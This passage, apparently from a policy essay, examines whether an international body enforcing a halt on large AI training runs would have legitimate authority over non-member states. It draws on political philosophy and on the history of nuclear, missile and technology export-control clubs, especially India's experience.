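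But the council would have authority over a state only where its judgement was better than the state's. In the November draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. A refusal might prevent a dangerous experiment, or it might protect an American or Chinese company from a competitor. If inspectors often refused for commercial reasons, other governments would do better to trust their own judgement, and the council would lose its authority over them on this question.

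Self-determination also matters under Raz's further condition. It seems that a country's people should decide whether to use AI in their schools or build a model in their own language, even if they decide badly. The same is not true of whether to take a serious chance of killing people abroad, so a halt body might have authority over that decision but not the others. The hard cases are those where one large model would meet these domestic needs and also carry that risk.

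This fits Raz's own view of international order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was sceptical of world government but thought states could remain "relatively sovereign" while international organisations made some binding regulations. Blake, in *Migration, Legitimacy, and International Society*, is more doubtful. Writing about migration, he argues that we have no reason to think transnational bodies have authority independent of the content of their decisions, or that they are likely to find justifiable principles. A new body overseeing the halt would have trouble answering him, because it would have no record of good decisions to cite.

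### What consent's defenders now claim

Some of the best-known defenders of state consent reject the simple argument from equality. The Swiss lawyer Samantha Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, denies that international law gets its legitimacy from consent. She still gives consent an important role because, as she argues in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), democratic peoples reasonably disagree about what international law should require, and consent lets each settle that disagreement through its own institutions.

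Besson treats consent as a "democratic state exception". An international rule may have authority for other reasons, such as those Raz gives, but a democracy that reasonably disagrees with the rule can decline to be bound. The exception requires basic political equality, and consent must be free, fair and informed. A dictator's refusal would therefore carry little weight, and so would a poor democracy's signature if signing was its only way to get chips.

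Besson also recognises that consent can paralyse international organisations. She and the Spanish philosopher José Luis Martí describe a "double bind". They argue that states are the institutions best organised to represent their peoples, so bypassing them makes an organisation less democratic. But if every state has an equal right to refuse, the organisation may be unable to act.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a model in which states form international institutions by fair voluntary agreement. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, explains that the model is morally based on the claims of individuals, which their states bring into international organisations by consenting. Martí, in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano’s Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, calls the model a very qualified form of statism that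 aims to preserve the autonomy of democratic states.

Christiano (2016) defends only a "qualified requirement of voluntary agreement". In his work on climate change, he argues that states have a duty to cooperate on morally urgent problems, and that a state needs a defensible reason to stay out. A reasonable belief that the scheme would not work or would treat the state very unfairly would count, but the mere fact that others would bear most of the harm would not.

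This seems a better principle than an unconditional veto. A government would have a poor case for rejecting a compute halt because it wanted to sell more powerful models than its rivals, but a good case for rejecting one that placed it under a council of two foreign powers. A government that refused for the second reason might owe the others a counterproposal and an honest effort to negotiate, but its refusal would not show bad faith.

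Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane also look for a middle position in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They reject both the idea that state consent is enough and the demand that global bodies be as democratic as states. They still give weight to the continuing consent of democratic states, but in their view legitimacy also depends on whether an institution does better than the feasible alternatives and whether outsiders can get the information they need to criticise it. A halt body that kept its evidence secret would struggle to meet the last requirement, even if the secrecy prevented others from copying a dangerous method.

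### A right to be obeyed and a right to stop someone

Suppose a guest at a party takes the car keys from a drunk driver. She may be entitled to do so, but this doesn't give her authority over him. She can't order him to attend a course on alcohol, or punish him for disobeying. If he sobers up, she has to give the keys back.

A halt body could be in the same position. It might be justified in stopping a dangerous project in a state that never joined, yet have no right to that state's obedience. Abecassis, who co-wrote the November draft, has described the proposal as something like a defensive military coalition. That description fits this more limited claim, because a coalition doesn't become an attacker's government by defending itself.

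Whether the body has authority affects what it would have to prove. With authority, it could choose a cautious limit and expect states to observe it even when a particular run was harmless. Without authority, it would have to show that the run was dangerous. That would be difficult for runs just above 10²⁴ FLOP, because developers had already trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025. It also couldn't demand that a non-member register its chips or ban certain research, unless this was necessary to prevent the danger. This leaves open how likely the harm would have to be, a problem that Robert Nozick raised about risky actions generally.

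The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an intermediate position, a weaker sense of legitimacy in which people have moral reasons to support an institution or not to interfere with it, but no general duty to obey it. A non-member might then have a reason not to help smugglers evade a halt, even if it were free to set its own limits at home.

The November draft by Scher and colleagues does not separate these claims. Under its terms, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Members could sensibly accept that presumption among themselves, because it prevents a member that cheats from exploiting uncertainty about its intentions. But a non-member never agreed to ask for authorisation, so applying the presumption to it treats a failure to obey as evidence of danger. The draft also permits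 protective action (cyber measures, seizure or military force) against non-members for activities "in violation of" its articles, although a state cannot violate a treaty that doesn't bind it. A body that claimed only the right to stop dangerous projects would need independent evidence of what a project was trying to do.

### What say an outsider should have

Even if a council has the right to stop a project, there is still the question of how it should decide when to use that right. Two principles from democratic theory are relevant to whether non-members should take part in those decisions.

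The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this includes far more people than it first appears to. Who is affected depends on which option wins, which depends partly on who votes. To avoid this circularity, the principle has to include everyone who might be affected by any option that could come up. Goodin concluded that nearly everyone would get a vote on nearly everything. He recognised that this was impractical and discussed compensating affected outsiders as an alternative.

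Non-members could use the principle to demand a say in a halt, since it would affect their hospitals, universities and companies. But people elsewhere could equally demand a say in a non-member's AI projects, which might kill them. The principle therefore undermines the claim that a country's training runs concern only that country, but it doesn't support a council of two.

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone an institution rules or coerces. Arash Abizadeh applied it to immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argued that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify them to both groups through institutions in which both can take part. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that a government coerces people when it forces them to do a particular thing, but only prevents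 them from doing something when it closes one option and leaves them reasonable alternatives.

On Miller's view, refusing to sell chips to a non-member would usually be prevention, while threatening to cut off its banks unless it closed a cluster would be coercion. Abizadeh's argument is harder to apply to an embargo, because chip exporters can refuse to sell without using force against the buyer, though they might use it against smugglers. Disabling chips a country already owns, or attacking its data centre, looks coercive on any reasonable view. So a non-member's claim to take part becomes stronger as the measures become more severe.

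Some versions of the principle count only people whom the institution's laws bind. Under the pacta tertiis rule, a halt treaty imposes no duties on a non-member state, so that state's people would have no claim even if the council ordered their data centre bombed. This odd result is a good reason to ask whom the council coerces as well as whom it legally binds.

A state can take part in a decision without voting on it. A vote gives it some control over the outcome, while a hearing only lets it present its case beforehand. If the council has to give reasons, the state and everyone else can check them. An appeal goes further by letting someone other than the council correct a mistake. The UN Charter already provides for such hearings in Article 32, which requires the Security Council to invite any state that is party to a dispute before it, even a non-member of the UN, to join the discussion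 without a vote.

The November draft gives non-members few ways to be heard by its two-member council. The council may invite other parties to its debates, but the draft has no provision for inviting non-members. Only parties can bring disputes, including complaints that another state has misused protective action, so a non-member whose data centre had been bombed could not bring a complaint. The council may ask non-members for information, so a suspected state could respond if asked.

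The draft requires a state that takes protective action to publicly explain its purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and say when it will stop. MIRI adds that the council would review whether a cyber or military action was necessary and proportionate. But the council decides by consensus, so if the United States had carried out the action, the council would need American agreement to find against it.

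The fifteen-member council is easier to defend to a state that could join. Under *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, every party votes in a conference that meets at least once a year and determines overall policy. A state that stayed outside would be giving up a share in those decisions. This still wouldn't satisfy Buchanan, who rejects majority voting by states as a way to make the international system democratic. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would have the same vote as India, and the citizens of a dictatorship might have no influence over their state's vote.

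The council could also change the technical limits with only six votes. Ten members make a quorum, and if the council fails to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting can approve a change. With ten present, the five permanent members would need to persuade only one other. The article has no provision for hearing a non-member first.

It would be fairly easy to add a hearing without slowing the council in an emergency, because non-members could present their case during the thirty days before the director's emergency changes need the council's approval. An appeal would need a reviewer outside the council. There is a partial precedent in the independent ombudsperson the UN Security Council created in 2009 to review requests from people and organisations to be removed from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. A similar office could examine the evidence against a non-member's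 project and recommend that members lift an embargo, though a government facing an air strike would need an answer much sooner.

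## How export-control clubs constrain states that never joined

Exporting governments can constrain a state without claiming authority over it. They agree among themselves what they will sell and on what terms, and a buyer that wants the goods has to accept those terms. Three supplier clubs have worked this way for decades. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and civilian technology with military uses, including computers. A halt body that kept AI chips from non-members would work in much the same way. India stayed outside all three clubs until 2016, and its history is the best evidence of what denying exports to a large country achieves.

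### From a shared list to a condition of supply

The nuclear controls grew out of a clause in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Because the seller must make sure this condition is met, the rule also affects buyers that never signed the treaty.

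The treaty did not define the equipment, so from 1971 to 1974 fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree a list. It became known as the "trigger list", because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. According to the Zangger Committee's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), its understandings "have no status in international law". Each government declared that it would apply them through its own export laws.

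The three clubs follow roughly the same procedure. Technical experts from the member governments propose what to list, and the members adopt the list by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Each government then writes the list into national law, which usually makes it an offence to export a listed item without a licence. Exporters apply to their own government, whose officials look at the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the goods will end up somewhere else. Officials may also use "catch-all" controls to stop an unlisted item if they have reason to think it is meant for a weapons programme.

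A refusal achieves little if the buyer can go to a supplier in another country. Club members therefore tell one another which sales they have refused, through denial notifications. Since 1992, NSG members have agreed that if one of them refuses a sale of dual-use equipment (goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses), the others will consult it before approving the same sale. The MTCR has a similar "no-undercut" policy. Wassenaar's rule is weaker, since a member that approves a sale another recently refused only has to report it afterwards. In all three clubs, the exporting government still makes the final decision.

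For the buyer, all this is a condition of supply. To get an item on the NSG's trigger list, the buyer's government has to give formal assurances that it will accept safeguards, protect the item from theft and not use it for explosives. It also has to promise not to pass on the most sensitive items without the supplier's consent, and any later recipient has to give the same assurances. A buyer that signs a safeguards agreement consents to a legal duty. If it refuses, it takes on no duty but doesn't get the item.

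The clubs thus stay within the pacta tertiis rule, though a state with no other supplier has less choice than this implies. They also need very little central administration. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna circulates its documents. The MTCR has no procedure for checking whether its members comply. National customs officers and prosecutors enforce the rules in the countries that already control the goods.

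### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and full-scope safeguards

India's nuclear test of May 1974 led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) dates the group to that year, while the group's own account begins with meetings in London in 1975, attended by Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. France was a major supplier but did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so it could join an informal group but not a committee of treaty parties. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 and then did little until 1991. It now has 48 participating governments.

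The Nuclear Suppliers Group made its most important change in 1992. Until then, a buyer outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could import a reactor by accepting inspections of that reactor and its fuel, while building others at home without inspection. At a meeting in Warsaw, the members agreed to make "full-scope" safeguards a condition of any significant new nuclear export to a state that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. The buyer would have to open all its present and future nuclear activities to inspection, including those that used no imported equipment.

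Suppliers would face the same choice under a compute halt. A supplier could ask to inspect only the data centre that houses its chips, or it could refuse to sell unless the buyer opened every large cluster in the country, including those with domestically made chips. The second demand is much closer to requiring the buyer to join, because it goes beyond the use of the supplier's own product and uses the sale as leverage over the buyer's other computing.

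The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a second control list in Warsaw, covering dual-use equipment, after inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had used such equipment in a secret weapons programme. In 1994 the group added a rule that a supplier should approve a sale only if satisfied that it won't contribute to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. Joining the treaty and accepting inspections therefore improves a state's chances of buying the goods but doesn't guarantee a sale.

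Buyers outside the group had no vote on any of this, although the full-scope condition had support beyond the group. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended it, and the 1995 conference endorsed it. This gave the condition a stronger claim to legitimacy than agreement among a few dozen exporters could. But India, Israel and Pakistan, the states it affected most, were not parties to the treaty and had no say at either conference.

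India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates are outside the NSG but have told the IAEA that they will voluntarily follow its guidelines. The group does not verify these declarations or grant privileges for them, though members may count them in favour of a later application to join. Maletta and colleagues report that the group's chair said in 2015 that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. If that count included all 48 NSG participants, 31 states outside the group had also adopted such lists.

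States outside the clubs had practical reasons to copy their control lists. Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls, and few governments had the resources to follow every development in nuclear technology themselves. Some officials have also reported that high-technology trade grew after their countries adopted such controls, although the evidence is anecdotal.

However, adopting the guidelines restricts only what a state exports. India and Pakistan could adhere to them and continue making nuclear weapons. A non-member of a compute halt might likewise agree to control its exports of AI chips and still train whatever models it liked. Its export controls would help the halt body prevent smuggling, but they would be weak evidence that the state accepted a cap.

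### Missile technology and sanctions on foreign firms

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, at first to restrict the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It has had 35 members since India joined in 2016, and China is still not a member.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range would be enough to reach important targets in many regional wars. These systems and their major parts, such as rocket stages and engines, fall into Category I. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these exports, granting licences only on rare occasions. They may never export factories for making Category I items. Less sensitive parts and materials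 fall into Category II, where members decide case by case.

The presumption applies whatever the buyer wants the rocket for. A vehicle that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead, so a space agency faces much the same restrictions as an army. A limit on training runs would also apply regardless of purpose, because 10²⁴ FLOP would count the same whether it was spent on a medical model or anything else.

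Members share the rules but apply them separately. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's exports. Nor can the others stop a member from reinterpreting the guidelines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that in July 2020 the United States decided to treat some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, partly to sell more of them. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the change, arguing that these drones pose nothing like the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. In September 2025 the State Department loosened its policy again and said it would review such sales much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. Even if the change was justified, a buyer whom Washington had refused under the old reading could not have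 reinterpreted the rule in the same way.

The United States also uses the MTCR list to punish trade that it does not license. A 1990 American law provides for sanctions on foreign companies whose trade in listed items helps a country outside the regime build missiles. For at least two years, a sanctioned company can lose American government contracts and export licences, and in serious cases the right to sell its products in the United States. The law generally exempts sales that another member government has authorised, so a company is safer if its government joins the regime.

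Washington used these powers in 1991 against two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. China agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines without becoming a member (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet*, 2017), and the United States lifted the sanctions. It imposed new ones in 1993 over the same trade, which suggests that China did not reliably keep the commitment it had made under pressure.

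A government that penalises a Chinese company for selling to Pakistan is trying to force two outsiders to give up a trade of their own. This is coercion in David Miller's sense, whereas a refusal to sell usually isn't. A halt body that punished third countries for selling chips to a non-member would need the stronger justification that coercion requires.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, through which Western allies had kept advanced technology from communist countries during the Cold War. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when they wanted to help Russia gain access to the world market in high technology. Russia became a founding member.

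COCOM's members could veto one another's exports to the countries it targeted. The Wassenaar Arrangement gives its members no such veto and names no target countries. Its members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, ranging from special materials and machine tools to electronics, computers and aircraft engines, but each government decides what to license. The arrangement has 42 members, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, even though the chipmaker TSMC is based there.

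The members can still agree on minor changes. In 2025 they revised entries including those for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed some underwater lighting and vision equipment that no longer had military significance. They were still considering membership applications, and their next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

The consensus rule has let Russia veto several more important additions to the list, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. A growing number of governments then adopted those controls themselves. European Union members did so in May 2025. This allowed the European Commission to add quantum computers and advanced chips to the EU's list that September, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Members accepted further controls in April 2026. The resulting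 list took effect on 20 November 2026 and covers more data-centre chips and more of the equipment for making them, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

As a member, Russia could veto a common rule, but it could not stop other members from refusing to sell it these goods. EU sanctions already forbade most sales to Russia of anything on the EU list, so each addition to the list extended the ban.

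The deadlock may have made export controls less predictable for other buyers. A country that wants chip-making equipment now has to follow several lists, some of which smaller groups wrote without the arrangement's consensus. American and European officials have discussed going further. WorldECR (2024) described an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia or carry on without it. A halt body whose council needed consensus could be bypassed in the same way. If China blocked a tighter limit on chips, the United States and its allies could impose one through their own export laws, and a country that had accepted the council as the only authority would face a second one.

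### What denial did to India's reactors

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada and the United States thought it had betrayed their trust. India had not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never joined.

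Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States had built a power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, but passed a law in 1978 that required full-scope safeguards and eventually stopped sending fuel. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, which shows how much India could gain when suppliers had different rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) removed most of those differences in 1992 by making full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. The condition did not apply to existing contracts, so Russia could still build two reactors at Kudankulam under an agreement the Soviet Union had signed in 1988.

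India responded by building its own reactors, mostly adapted from the Canadian design. It had planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but reached less than 3,000. In 2008 its reactors ran at about half capacity because of a uranium shortage. The denial of exports clearly contributed, but so did a lack of money and delays in opening Indian mines. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why civilian nuclear programmes succeed or fail, which mostly attribute the outcome to domestic politics and economics and give export controls little weight.

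Denying India nuclear exports did not prevent it from becoming a nuclear-armed state. In May 1998, 24 years after its first test, it tested five more devices, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India could have tested again much sooner, and the delay was largely a political choice. NSG members met in Vienna that October and reaffirmed their guidelines, which already excluded both countries.

### The Cray and the PARAM

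The closest precedent for withholding compute is a supercomputer sale in the 1980s. India asked the United States for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24. American officials worried that India might use it to design nuclear weapons, or that its technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. In 1987 they approved only the one-processor X-MP/14, for forecasting the monsoon, and attached conditions on its use. This was an American licensing decision, made years before Wassenaar existed. Japan, the only other major supplier, coordinated its controls with Washington, so India could not buy a Japanese machine instead.

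The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune in 1988 and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. In 1991 the centre presented the PARAM 8000, which linked dozens of small processors to work on different parts of a problem at once. Its theoretical top speed exceeded that of the Cray that India had wanted, but parallel machines of that time were harder to program and rarely came near their top speed on real work. American manufacturers had also moved on to much faster machines. India later sold PARAM computers abroad, including to Russia.

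The refusal probably sped up the PARAM project and made it easier to fund, and Indians often describe it as a denial that backfired. But India's National Aeronautical Laboratory had begun building its own parallel computer, the Flosolver, in 1986, so some of this work would have happened anyway. At most, the controls delayed India's access to a machine of that class by about four years and kept the country some distance behind the leaders.

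India could import the PARAM's processors, which were transputers that the British company Inmos had designed for parallel computing. The United States had restricted the finished supercomputer while the parts for a rough substitute remained on sale. A compute halt would try to avoid this mistake by controlling the chips themselves. A country that could not buy AI chips would have to make them, which takes far more than three years and a team of good engineers. The PARAM is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a state could escape a chip embargo, though a better one to how its government is likely to react.

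### The Russian rocket engines

The dispute over cryogenic engines involved both missile controls and American sanctions. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, kept extremely cold. They get more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, so they are useful for lifting heavy communications satellites to high orbits. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation agreed to buy engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos.

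In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on India's space agency, ISRO, and Russia's Glavkosmos, on the ground that their deal for rocket engines and the technology to make them violated the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Neither India nor Russia belonged to the regime. Washington was offering Russia a share of the commercial launch market and a part in the space station, and in July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology and supply only finished engines. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995. India, which had not agreed to these terms, eventually received seven engines and had to learn how to make its own.

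India took about twenty years to develop its own cryogenic rocket stage. It flew Russian engines from 2001. Its own stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. Some of the delay had causes other than export controls, including a false espionage case in 1994 against scientists working on the project.

The effect on missiles is harder to find. Cryogenic fuel is a poor choice for a weapon because it boils away and crews have to load it shortly before launch. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel. In April 2012 it tested the Agni-V, which has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres and could reach Beijing, almost two years before it had a working cryogenic engine of its own. The wider missile controls may well have slowed the Agni programme, which also needed restricted materials and parts. But the best-known refusal mainly affected satellite launches, because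 the rule covered the whole class of rocket engines.

A body enforcing a compute halt could make the same error. If it blocked a cluster that a country wanted for weather forecasting, the country would lose the forecasts, but this would reduce the danger from AI only if someone could have used the cluster to train large models. Someone often could with general-purpose chips, so the case for blocking the cluster is stronger than the case for blocking the engine.

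### The 2008 waiver

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would resume civil nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope condition required buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and India would not let inspectors into its weapons plants. On 6 September 2008 the group's members agreed to exempt India alone. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had been among the most reluctant, and any one of them could have blocked the exemption under the consensus rule, but none did after heavy American pressure.

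The exception rested on India's promises to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. India also promised to follow the NSG's guidelines, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and support talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for bombs. In return, members could sell nuclear goods to India for its safeguarded civilian facilities. They agreed to report these sales to one another and to consult regularly.

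India gained fuel almost at once. According to Business Standard's *Australia to Uzbekistan* (2026), it imported about 18,800 tonnes of uranium for its safeguarded reactors between 2008–09 and 2024–25, roughly ten times what it needed in 2025. By April 2026, 16 reactors totalling 6,380 megawatts were running on imported fuel under IAEA inspection. Australia, which had sold uranium only to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dropped that rule for India and signed an agreement in 2014, but the two countries didn't settle the practical arrangements until July 2026.

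New foreign reactors have been slower to come. In 2010 India passed a law that made suppliers liable for accidents, which kept most foreign companies away. ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) quotes the head of an American industry group, who complained that twenty years had passed since the first trade mission after the pact. She hoped a new Indian law would help. The American reactors many people had expected still had not been built, which suggests that the earlier embargo was only one obstacle.

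India also began joining the clubs, entering the MTCR in June 2016 and Wassenaar in December 2017. MTCR membership gives no formal right to technology, and members are supposed to treat one another as cautiously as they treat outsiders, but in practice joining seems to have helped India. India and Russia had built the BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 kilometres, just below the regime's threshold. In March 2017 they tested a version that could fly about 450 kilometres.

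India applied to the NSG in May 2016 and is still waiting. Members are supposed to consider whether an applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. China insists on treaty membership, and under the consensus rule its objection is enough to block India. In June 2026, Slovakia again promised a "constructive approach" to India's application, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. The waiver gives India most of the trade it wanted, but no vote on the rules. In 2011, for example, the NSG allowed transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology only to parties to the treaty, which again excluded India from the most sensitive part of the trade.

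These clubs tend to admit states that have something to sell. An NSG applicant should be able to supply goods on the group's control lists, or at least have them pass through its territory. Decades of being denied technology pushed India to build its own reactors and rockets, which made it a more useful member because it could now export them. If a chip club followed this pattern, a poor country with no chip industry would be unlikely to get a seat, while a holdout that built its own factories might be invited to join.

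The waiver brought more Indian reactors under inspection and tied India more closely to the group's export rules. Supporters could reasonably say that the old full-scope rule had done neither. But that rule had required a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, and India opened only those it classed as civilian. The original plan left eight of its power reactors outside safeguards. Imported fuel for the civilian reactors also allowed India to keep more of its own uranium for weapons, if it chose to.

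The condition still applies to everyone else, though it has become harder to defend as a general rule. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China kept building reactors there, making the disputed claim that an agreement from before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered them, and the other members could not stop it. States that had given up the option of nuclear weapons to gain access to civilian technology saw India get much the same access while keeping its weapons. A large state deciding whether to join a compute halt might conclude that it could get better terms by staying out and waiting, though Pakistan, which has a smaller market and weaker support in the NSG, has been waiting since 2008.

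## The non-aligned case against the clubs

Pakistan has long called India's waiver a double standard. Many states that never sought nuclear weapons also object to the supplier clubs, usually through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states that takes joint positions at the United Nations. NAM and the governments that side with it complain that the rules discriminate, that outsiders had no part in making them, that they hold back development, that suppliers apply them with double standards, and that powerful states use them for commercial or strategic ends. Governments outside a compute halt would probably make much the same complaints.

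### The right to peaceful uses

These complaints rest in large part on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first paragraph preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they do not spread or acquire nuclear weapons. In the second, the parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. NAM regards this as part of a "grand bargain", in which most states renounced nuclear weapons and expected help with power stations, medicine and farming in return.

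Governments disagree about whether the bargain obliges any particular supplier to sell. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at the treaty's review conference that May, called on parties to fulfil their Article IV obligations on exports and asked the conference to reject any restriction on equipment that states need for peaceful uses. According to Maletta and colleagues, the United States told the 2005 conference that Article IV gives no unconditional right to a transfer, and that a supplier may first judge whether the sale fits the treaty's aims. France argued in 2004 that the right covers only non-sensitive items, though it suggested that the NSG might be too strict about those.

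The text supports the suppliers on the narrow point that no single one of them has to sell. It names no seller, price or date, and a promise to facilitate trade is weaker than a promise to sell. But if every supplier agreed to refuse a buyer, the buyer's right would be worth little, and suppliers that had promised to facilitate trade would have broken that promise. NAM therefore has a better case against a club, whose members consult one another before selling what one of them has refused, than against a single reluctant exporter.

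No treaty gives states a similar right to AI chips. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only nuclear energy and applies only to the treaty's parties, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons have comparable clauses for their own fields. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) goes further. It recognises an inalienable right of "all States" to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, in any field, regardless of which treaties they have joined. The Assembly can only recommend, so a state that could not buy chips would have no way to enforce this right, though it could fairly say that more than half of the UN's members voted for the resolution.

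It is also unclear what would count as a peaceful use of compute. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether a nuclear activity is permitted depends largely on its purpose, and inspectors can check that nobody has diverted uranium from a power station to a bomb. MIRI fears that a company could cause a catastrophe with a model it intended only for civilian use. If MIRI is right, a government could not secure access to chips by proving its good intentions, and a right modelled on Article IV would have to depend on whether the use was safe.

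### Unequal rules

In its 2026 statement, NAM complains of "non inclusive and targeted" export-control regimes that restrict peaceful exports to developing countries. Part of the inequality comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. The NSG requires every buyer except those five to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. Some suppliers also want all these buyers to accept the stricter inspections of an additional protocol. Brazil has called this an unnecessary burden while the nuclear-weapon states neglect their own duty to disarm. Egypt also rejects the condition. It argued in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of governments' views, that military uses of nuclear material have always posed a greater danger than civilian plants.

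Australia chairs the Australia Group, a similar club for chemical and biological materials. Australia replied that the group treats members and non-members alike, since joining gives a state no right to controlled goods. This reasonably answers a complaint that members favour one another, but Egypt and Brazil were complaining about the privileges of states with nuclear weapons.

A compute halt would meet this objection better than the nuclear rules do, because American and Chinese companies would have to stop too. But a cap on training would apply only to new models, so the leading companies would keep the larger models they had already trained, and a country that started later could not train a model of that size while the cap lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar line when it recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967.

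That treaty at least combined the line with a promise to disarm. The Non-Aligned Movement insisted in its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament". In a halt agreement, the leaders could make a comparable promise to retire their largest models or to sell access to them on equal terms. Selling access would probably be easier for them, but other countries would then depend on the same few companies.

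### Rules that outsiders did not write

Egypt also complained that suppliers had created the clubs outside the UN's negotiating bodies, so the clubs' rules did not have to reflect the interests of the UN's wider membership. China argued that exporters, importers and users should decide on export controls together. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) called taking part in such decisions an inalienable right of all UN members.

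One NSG rule shows how valuable membership can be. Since 2011 the group's guidelines have required buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to have an additional protocol, but they accept a regional inspection arrangement instead. According to Maletta and colleagues, this apparently refers to the joint system that Argentina and Brazil run with the IAEA. Both countries belong to the NSG, and either could have blocked the new rule. Egypt also objected to the protocol, but it had no vote to use in bargaining for an alternative.

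In its reply to the UN, Canada said that the clubs admit members on transparent and objective criteria, publish their control lists and answer outsiders' questions. It suggested that governments worried about lost trade should raise it with the clubs. Outsiders can voice their concerns this way, but existing members still decide by consensus whom to admit and what to change.

The suppliers have a better argument about speed. The NSG revises its lists every year, and Maletta and colleagues expect that a UN-wide body, which would presumably also need consensus, would struggle to assess new technology in time. This is a good reason to let a small group of experts draft a list of chips, but a much weaker reason to let the same group set the conditions for buying them.

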